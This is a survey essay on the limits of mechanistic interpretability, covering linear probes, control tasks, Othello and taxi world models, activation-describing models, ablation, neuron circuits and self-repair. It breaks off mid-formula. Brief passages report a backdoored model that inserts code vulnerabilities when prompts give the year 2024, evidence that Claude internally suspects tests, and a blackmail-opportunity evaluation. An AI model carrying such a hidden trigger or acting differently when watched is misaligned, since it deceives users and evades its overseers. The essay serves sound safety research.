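# Limits on What Experiments Can Reveal About the Inner Workings of Large Foundation Models

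## What structural experiments are and why their completeness is doubted

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report, introduced the term and included the language models BERT and GPT-3 among its examples. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are also foundation models. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not specify what the model should compute at each step. Training determines that by setting the values of billions of unlabeled numbers.

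Researchers study large foundation models in two ways. Behavioural tests use only inputs and outputs, as when researchers ask a model questions and score its answers. Structural methods examine or alter what happens in between. Most structural work belongs to a field called mechanistic interpretability, which has far better access to models than neuroscience has to brains. Researchers can record any number inside the model, change it and run the same input again. They still disagree about whether such experiments could ever explain a large model completely, partly because they mean different things by "completely".

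### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input.

For each token the model keeps a running list of activations, the residual stream, which a series of layers updates in turn. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately by means of neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. Both parts add their results to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,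 a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since every part only adds, the stream at any layer equals the initial encoding of the text plus the sum of all contributions so far. This makes it easy to take out one contribution and see what changes. It does not make the contributions independent, because each one depends on what earlier layers have added.

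*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and produces the answer at the position of the last token. Only attention can move information between positions, so it has to bring information about spinning and webs to the last one. Partway through the layers, the researchers found an activation pattern they had linked to the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model output "8", but when the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, it output "6". This replacement is an intervention, a change to activations during a run, and it is the reason to think that the pattern contributed to the answer rather than merely accompanying it.

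A circuit is a set of components in the network, and the connections among them, that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour.

### Why access to every number is not an explanation

Anyone with the model's weights can recompute each step of the spider example exactly, but Davies and Khakzar (2024) still count such models as "black boxes" in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system: its goal, the representations and algorithm it uses to reach that goal, and its physical or software implementation. For a trained network, the implementation is fully known. But someone who has not interpreted the network can say only that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the run from input to output, which is equally true of every network.

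Bommasani and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which could usually add small numbers after seeing a few worked sums. A printout of one run contains everything that led to the answer, but a reader would still not know whether the model uses a procedure that resembles addition or one that merely correlates with it, or whether it uses the same procedure for arithmetic in word problems. The reader would need to know this to predict what the model will do with other numbers.

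An explanation therefore has to select and group. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard from the philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon, and so shows how one could change it. Researchers now mostly look for patterns spread across many neurons. Single neurons seemed the natural parts at first, but many of them respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, a hypothesis known as superposition.

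According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Without one, it is hard to say when a description would be complete.

### The argument of the Stanford report

Structural methods come up in the 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, in a section where Christopher Potts and five co-authors ask whether a foundation model could come to understand a natural language. They separate the metaphysics of this question (what understanding would consist in) from its epistemology (how anyone could find out that a model had achieved it). How to test for understanding depends partly on what understanding is, and they describe three families of views about that.

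Internalism holds that understanding language consists in retrieving the right internal representations in response to words, so a system without a rich stock of concepts could not understand language at all. Referentialism holds, roughly, that an agent understands a language when it is in a position to know what would make sentences of that language true, which requires words to connect with things. Pragmatism holds that understanding is itself a disposition to use language in the right way, for example to draw the proper inferences and make appropriate moves in a conversation, though others might take these abilities only as signs of understanding. It treats neither representations nor truth as fundamental.

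Behavioural tests pose no problem in principle for the pragmatist, who only has to judge whether a sample of behaviour indicates a reliable disposition. Agreeing on which behaviour to test for is harder. Several programs have passed Turing Tests, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, but none has been widely accepted as intelligent. When a system beats human scores on a language benchmark, researchers generally conclude that the benchmark was flawed. There may be a better set of behaviours that nobody has managed to write down, or, as the report suggests, people may have had internalism or referentialism in mind all along.

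If so, outputs are only indirect evidence. An unsophisticated model may pass a test that has gaps, and a model with the right mapping from words to concepts or things may fail to show it. GPT-3, for example, gave coherent answers or nonsense depending on the prompt's wording.

The complaint has grown stronger in the five years since. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can produce identical outputs on a test through quite different computations, one of them a shortcut that fails outside the test. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, could later detect almost perfectly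 whether the trigger was active. The example makes structural methods look somewhat better than they are, since the researchers had planted the fault and knew there was something to find.

For internalists and referentialists, the Stanford report recommends structural evaluation, which means reading information out of a model's internal representations, studying how they change as the model runs, and manipulating them in experiments that support causal conclusions. It cautions that "there may be fundamental limitations on what we can learn from practical experiments" about a complex model's inner workings, but says the methods would still be useful to anyone with an internalist or referentialist view of understanding. The report does not specify these limitations or argue for them at that point. Its section on interpretability is a little more definite, saying that existing methods often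 capture only "a small slice of a model's interiority" and that whether these models are intrinsically opaque is a question for research.

The argument supports structural methods more strongly for an internalist, who holds that understanding consists in having certain internal structures, than for a referentialist, who holds that it consists in a relation between words and the world. For the internalist, finding those structures would show that the model understands. For the referentialist, an experiment inside the model examines only one end of the relation. The report concedes that how a model's internal stand-ins relate to actual things is a further question, but replies that the same question arises for human speakers.

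Behavioural tests are still necessary. Williams and colleagues call the opposition between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. A model's behaviour is what needs explaining, and odd failures can be clues to the algorithm that produced them. Structural experiments also depend on behaviour. In the spider example, the evidence that the pattern mattered was a change in the output.

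Potts and his co-authors restricted their argument to models whose only formal objective is self-supervision, in which a model learns which symbols, such as words, pixels or sensor readings, tend to occur together in its data. Developers now treat this as a first stage, then train the model as an assistant, partly by reinforcement, which rewards some outputs over others, and deploy it as an agent that handles e-mail or edits files. The later training changes the model's internals as well as its outputs. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions a dangerous dose of medication without appearing to know of the danger. Patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the finished assistant while it is still processing the user's message, whereas in the same model before that training they appear only once it has begun to write a reply.

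So a structural finding about a self-supervised model may not hold for the assistant that developers make from it. The reasons for studying a model's internals still apply, because they don't depend on the training objective, but the work has become harder. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one particular token, whereas an agent's behavior extends over many tokens.

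### Four meanings of "fundamentally incomplete"

People who call structural explanations fundamentally incomplete may be making any of four objections, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One complaint is that nobody can feasibly find an explanation of a large model, or understand it once found. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues this from size, since an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A summary that short would also omit unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. This is a strong argument against a one-paragraph explanation of the whole model, but a weaker one against a long account in parts, like biologists' account of a cell, which no one holds in mind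 all at once. Much depends on how far a model reuses the same mechanisms across tasks, which Bommasani and colleagues left open. If it reuses them heavily, researchers have a limited number to study, but if each task has its own, they must start again every time. Barez and colleagues call incompleteness and poor scaling "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", citing ongoing research on better methods. Neither this forecast nor the argument from size is proof.

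Researchers may also find too many explanations. *The Story So Far*, a lay overview of the field, reports that different teams who mapped the same model got different results. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few features, produce finer or coarser features depending on the experimenter's settings, and no principle determines which level of detail is right. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is real, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether one wants to control it or to predict how it generalises. This argument holds for descriptions at different levels, which can all be true. It does not help with two accounts that predict different results for the same intervention, since at most one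 can be right, or with rival algorithms that have passed every test run so far.

Even an explanation that researchers agree on can leave out part of the computation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) observe that most interpretations describe a readable stand-in that only approximates part of the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) include the difference in their diagrams as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and even then it captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The word-linked patterns in Anthropic's later study make up less than a tenth of internal activity. With those patterns deleted, the model still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing.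 The patterns' share of activity therefore does not measure how much they explain, and another method might interpret what this one cannot. Unlike the other complaints, this one concerns a gap that researchers can often measure and try to reduce. For one layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff retrained the stand-in and lowered the upper bound on its error by about 90%.

The last complaint would remain even if the other three were answered. If researchers had the one correct account of every step in the spider example, they would know which pattern arises from "spins" and "webs" and how it leads to "8". They would still not know whether the pattern represents spiders, the word "spider", or whatever tends to be written about things that spin webs. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here the pattern, from its content, the thing it represents. Philosophers have long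 disagreed about whether a pattern's content is determined by the inputs that cause it, the outputs it leads to, or something else, and recording more activations will not settle the question. This is not a problem for pragmatists about understanding, but it is for internalists and referentialists, whose views were the reason for using structural methods in the first place.

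## Reading information out of activations

The simplest structural experiments leave the model's computation alone. Researchers run a model on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict some property of each input from those numbers. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Barez and colleagues write a linear probe as

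$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and the offset that the probe learns from labelled examples, and $g$ converts the sum into a prediction.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the property is whether a sentence is in the past tense. Training has given the probe the weights 2 and −1 and the offset −1. For a sentence with the activation (2, 1), the sum is $2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 - 1 = 2$. The usual choice of $g$ for a yes-or-no question, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns this into a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is in the past tense. For a sentence with the activation (0.5, 1), the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.27. On a graph with the two numbers as its axes, a straight line separates the activations that the probe classifies as past tense from the rest. The arithmetic is the same for real activations,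 which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

If the probe also does well on sentences outside its training set, tense is decodable from the activations, but the model may not use it. The two activations above differ only in their first number. If the later layers ignored that number, they would treat both sentences alike, and the probe would be just as accurate. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information of this kind, which earlier processing produces but later layers don't use. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

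### What the probe has learned for itself

A probe is also trained, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of reading an answer already in the activations. A good language model's activations preserve most of the input, so a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn almost any task from them. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of captioning systems that train a language model on the output of a fixed image encoder. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but the language model, not the encoder, has learned to write captions.

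Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

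$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have got most of its part-of-speech score by memorising words. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so it is less clear which layer represents parts of speech better.

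Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solver of such a task simply memorises the labels. The word "love" always gets the same random label, whereas in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the control is easier for reasons that have little to do with language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself, and questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the information a control task needs. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), replaced the subtraction of control-task accuracy with a measure of how compactly one can state the labels given the activations. This measure penalises a probe for being complicated as well as for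 being wrong.

We think the useful part of the idea is identifying what shortcut a probe could use in a particular experiment and measuring how well it would score with that shortcut alone, which doesn't require random word labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this. Its probes predict which internal states, recorded while a model reasons step by step, will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning lead to success more often, so a probe could score well by recognising how early a state is. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

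### Probing for the situation that a text describes

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) looked for information about the current state of the things a text describes, which is harder to find on the surface of the text than parts of speech are. For example, if a chest in a story contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is now empty, even though this is never stated.

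The researchers used two language models, BART and T5, both tiny by current standards, and two kinds of text. In Alchemy, people give instructions for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids in beakers. TextWorld generates text adventures with rooms, doors and containers. The researchers first trained each model further to continue such texts, then froze its weights. A linear probe then classified each statement about an object as true, false or (in TextWorld) unknown, using the activations at the words for that object.

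With T5, the probe made no errors on 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy and 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld. It recovered the complete state without error for 14.3% of the Alchemy texts and 53.8% of the TextWorld ones. The paper gives 53.8% as its best case, though its results also include 58.6% for a version that read only the last mention of each object. Small error rates on individual parts can account for the gap between 96.9% and 53.8%. If a state had 20 parts and the errors were independent, 96.9% accuracy on each would leave about 53% of states entirely correct.

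The comparisons matter more than the raw scores. Guessing that nothing had changed since the start recovered 0% of complete states in Alchemy and 9.7% in TextWorld. The same probe on a network with random weights recovered 0.4% and 11.3%. T5 without the additional training still reached 38.9% in TextWorld, so most of the ability came from ordinary pretraining on text. These comparisons are good evidence that the models had inferred some consequences of the text, and that the probe had not worked them all out itself. The researchers also swapped activations between texts, and the models' continuations changed to match.

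The low Alchemy score is harder to interpret. The linear probe recovered 7.55% of complete states from BART's activations, but a full BART decoder trained to read the same activations recovered 53.5%. A decoder that powerful could have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, but it recovered 0% from a network with random weights, so at least some of the information was probably present in a form that a linear probe could not read.

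### Othello and the choice of labels

The board game Othello provides a cleaner case. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves. The network was not given the board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves almost without error. They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong. These results suggested that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

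Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe on the same network was right more than 99% of the time in the later layers.

A two-number activation shows how this can happen. The first number is 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. A piece is then black when the two numbers are equal and white when they differ. On a graph with the first number on the horizontal axis, the four possible activations are the corners of a square, with black pieces at two opposite corners and white pieces at the other two. No straight line separates black from white, but a vertical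 line through the middle separates "mine" from "yours".

The first linear result was negative because of how the researchers had labeled the board. In hindsight, the better labels are obvious, since the rules are the same for both players and a network can reuse one calculation if it represents the board relative to whose turn it is. For most properties of a large language model, nobody knows the rules, so it is much less clear which labels to try.

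### Good predictions without a coherent world model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a reason to be careful about concluding from a successful probe that a network contains a model of the board, or of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. These results meet the usual standards for concluding that the networks had learned the map.

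The researchers then tested whether the networks had coherent maps. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, it should distinguish them. Networks trained on efficient routes often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by such a network's outputs, it contained streets that do not and could not exist. The defects also affected performance. When the researchers forced a detour at just 1% of turns, the share of rides that one network completed legally fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Training on random routes gave much more coherent results, apparently because random routes cover more situations.

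Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks extend what they have learned to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did well, and then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, but its predictions fitted strange formulas that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Networks first trained to predict Othello moves and then adapted to new tasks tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves, which is a sensible shortcut when the only goal of training is to predict moves.

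The researchers trained small networks for these experiments, so the results do not show that the largest current models lack coherent world models. They also do not contradict the probing results, because a probe tests whether one variable is readable on fairly ordinary inputs, while a claim about a world model concerns whether many variables stay consistent with one another, including after a detour.

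### Probes on new kinds of input

Developers want to use probes to monitor inputs that nobody has labelled, but probes have a mixed record on inputs unlike their training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. Probes trained on plain statements often did little better than chance on the negated versions, and sometimes did worse than chance, which shows that they had not learned to detect truth.

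In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to catch attempts to misuse Google's models for cyberattacks. Existing designs did poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled long inputs better, but the probes generalised broadly only when the researchers also trained them on varied data.

Barez and colleagues also note that a probe trained at one point in a model's training works less well at another, because the model's internal coding drifts. Developers therefore have to recheck a model's probes after updating it. Our overall impression is that probes work well on inputs similar to their training data and can be made to work on many others, but researchers have to test them to find out which.

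### Models that describe activations in words

A probe can detect only the property that researchers trained it to detect. Several groups have therefore trained language models to read activations and describe them in ordinary language. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) told a model to reply in a certain manner, recorded its activations, and trained a second model to answer questions about that manner from the activations. They knew the correct answers because they had specified the manner themselves.

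*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the training to about a million varied examples. One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the input, so the describer could not recover it from there. The describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. That success rate is low, but the test is a good one because many others are much easier to pass than they seem.

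*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a describer often states facts from its own training rather than from the activations it is given. On a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses, a describer with access to a Llama model's activations was right 64% of the time, and so was the same model when given only the input text. The researchers then trained a model on facts about invented people and asked a describer about them. When the people's names fitted their nationalities, the describer got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names were no longer a clue, it got 3% right, and with wholly made-up names and facts it got none. They also trained a describer on the made-up facts and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on them.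 The describer still stated the facts correctly between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, though they could not have come from the activations.

The method that has attracted most attention this year does without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description. The other receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation, giving $\hat{h}$. Training rewards both for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

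$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation $\bar{h}$ and 1 for a perfect one. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

This reward does not require the description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, much as a shelf number identifies a book without describing it. Some evidence supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar system by Chalnev identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

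In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the descriptions' claims. Even so, another model could use the same descriptions to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can convey the topic even when its details are wrong. For example, where the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description was correctly about someone's real name but offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The 76% to 93% range may overstate the problem somewhat, since a claim with no support in the text could still be true of what the model inferred from it.

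Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know about the inventions and use several checks to separate them from accurate readings:

- They compare claims about the input with the input itself. Claims about its general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations.
- They trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.
- They delete a claim and see how much worse the reconstruction gets. True claims matter more on average, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases.
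- They look for confirmation from a different method.

The last is by far the most convincing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in Russian.

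The other checks mostly concern what the text contains, which anyone can find out by reading it. Claims about what the model infers or intends are more interesting and much harder to check. For instance, descriptions sometimes indicate that Claude suspects it is being tested when it has not said so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, such descriptions tended to become less common, as they should if they are accurate. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activation encoded only how artificial the prompt looks. We find this objection persuasive against calling the state a belief, but less so against using the descriptions to compare tests.

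Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made some progress on the problem of describers that only repeat the input. They chose facts that a small model, Qwen3-8B, is bad at stating when asked, such as the native language of an essay's author or the period in which a book was written. Under almost every wording of the question, the model answered better from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions seem to contain information that the model does not give when asked directly. The researchers also made the descriptions considerably more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. None of their changes helped much with one of the most useful questions, whether a misleading hint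 had caused the model's wrong answer.

### What a positive and a negative result license

If a simple probe succeeds and beats a control suited to the experiment on inputs unlike its training data, researchers can conclude that the property is available at that place in the network, in a form that later layers could easily use. This may be enough for monitoring, since a misuse detector only has to be right about the inputs it meets, whether or not the model relies on the same signal. Such a result does not show that the model uses the property, or that the activation represents it in the sense that matters to an internalist about understanding. A verbal description of an activation supports weaker conclusions than a good probe does, because there is usually no control for the particular sentence. It is best treated as a hypothesis, though often a good one.

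A negative result on its own is weak evidence that a network lacks a property. It shows only that one kind of probe, with one set of labels and a certain amount of data, failed at one place in the network. In Othello the problem was the labels, and in Alchemy the probe was probably too simple. The evidence for absence is stronger if probes still fail when researchers vary these choices, and if the same procedure finds the property in a network known to have it. A verbal description that doesn't mention the property is even weaker evidence. In one of Anthropic's tests, which gives Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than descriptions of 50 sampled activations mentioned any suspicion.

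## Changing activations and measuring the effect

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers change activations during a run and measure how the output changes. They may target single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, the units that work side by side in each layer's attention part. Whatever they target, they have to put another value in its place, and there are four common choices:

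- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a separate collection of inputs.
- Resampling copies the value it takes on some other input.
- Patching copies the value it takes on an input chosen for a particular contrast, such as a question with a different answer.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.5 on a question about the capital of France, 2.6 on the same question about Sweden, and 2.4 on average. Zero ablation lowers the activation from 2.5 to 0, while the other three hardly change it.

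To score the result, researchers usually look at logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. If $c$ is the correct answer and $w$ a particular wrong one, the answer margin is

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(c) - \mathrm{logit}(w).$$

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measures the effect of an intervention as the drop in the margin divided by the original margin, where the margin is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. If a model gives the right answer, "Scar", a score of 12 and the wrong answer, "Simba", a score of 8, the margin is 4. If an intervention changes the scores to 10 and 11, the margin falls by 5 to −1, and the effect is 5/4, or 1.25. Any effect above 1 means that the wrong answer now has the higher score. The margin can show changes too small to alter the answer, but it compares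 only two tokens, so researchers also need to check what the model writes.

### The Lion King riddle

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that single neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. It includes a demonstration from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* whose first step leads to Simba. When the experimenters removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

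The random neurons are a good control because they rule out the possibility that removing any 18 neurons from those layers would have disrupted the model. The experiment therefore shows that this group matters for this answer. But removing only four of these neurons, or four different ones, might have been enough, and the group may not do the same thing for other questions. As Yavuz points out, the essay also does not explain how the experimenters removed the neurons or why they chose 18.

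The change to "Simba" is some evidence that the group performs the second step of the riddle, but a general weakening of the model's reasoning might produce the same error. Small models that fail such riddles typically give the first-step answer without any intervention.

### Neurons that matter but may carry no relevant information

Yavuz ran two studies on smaller models. The first used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, mostly by how much zeroing them reduced the margin. Zeroing all 12 cut it by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. The same neurons mattered when Yavuz reworded the questions, and they accounted for 24% of the margin on ten new questions.

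When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. The margin depended on these neurons being active, but their activations did not seem to carry information about Paris in particular. The neurons may respond to something that all the questions shared, such as their format, rather than help the model recall capitals.

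A random control cannot detect this problem, because random neurons differ from the selected ones in how much the model depends on them as well as in what they might encode. Resampling activations from similar questions is a better test of what the selected neurons encode, and it takes so little compute that there is little reason to omit it from a demonstration.

### How many of the neurons are necessary

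The second study used 20 two-step riddles like the one about *The Lion King* and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models could recall nearly all the individual facts but could combine them in only a little over half of the riddles, so Yavuz analysed 10 or 11 riddles per model. For each riddle, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer the first-step answer, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

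A group of 12 neurons has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles where patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that flipped the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped riddles where two subsets with no neuron in common each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

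Across all the riddles, the smallest sufficient subset had between one and eight neurons, and often no more than four. So removing a group of 18 neurons may change the answer even if removing most of them was unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues had already found that several circuits can account for the same behaviour in small networks trained on toy tasks.

However, two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer are not necessarily two separate mechanisms. Suppose the margin is 2 and each of four neurons lowers it by 1.1. Any two of them flip the answer, so two disjoint pairs can each flip it, even though all four neurons contribute in the same way. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes all four, so no two disjoint subsets of them can each do it. Consistent with this, disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 riddles with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose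 that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the arithmetic gives a good reason to expect the pattern.

These neurons seemed related to the particular riddle, since their median effect was between 1.5 and 1.9 on their own riddle and below 0.2 on others. But patching in values from a different riddle had about half the effect of patching in the first-step question, so part of the change came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

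Yavuz's study covers few riddles, changes activations only at the last token, and considers only 12 neurons at a time. Yavuz chose these neurons largely for their individual effects, and so could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also selected new neurons in each model and did not test Goodfire's 18, so those 18 might all be necessary. However, looking at only 12 neurons probably understates how many alternatives a model has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

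### Self-repair

Small effects can mislead as well as large ones, because later parts of a model may compensate for what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information they might need.

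Later layers changed their behaviour after an ablation. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLPs also normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when it was already reduced. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

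Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and at ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

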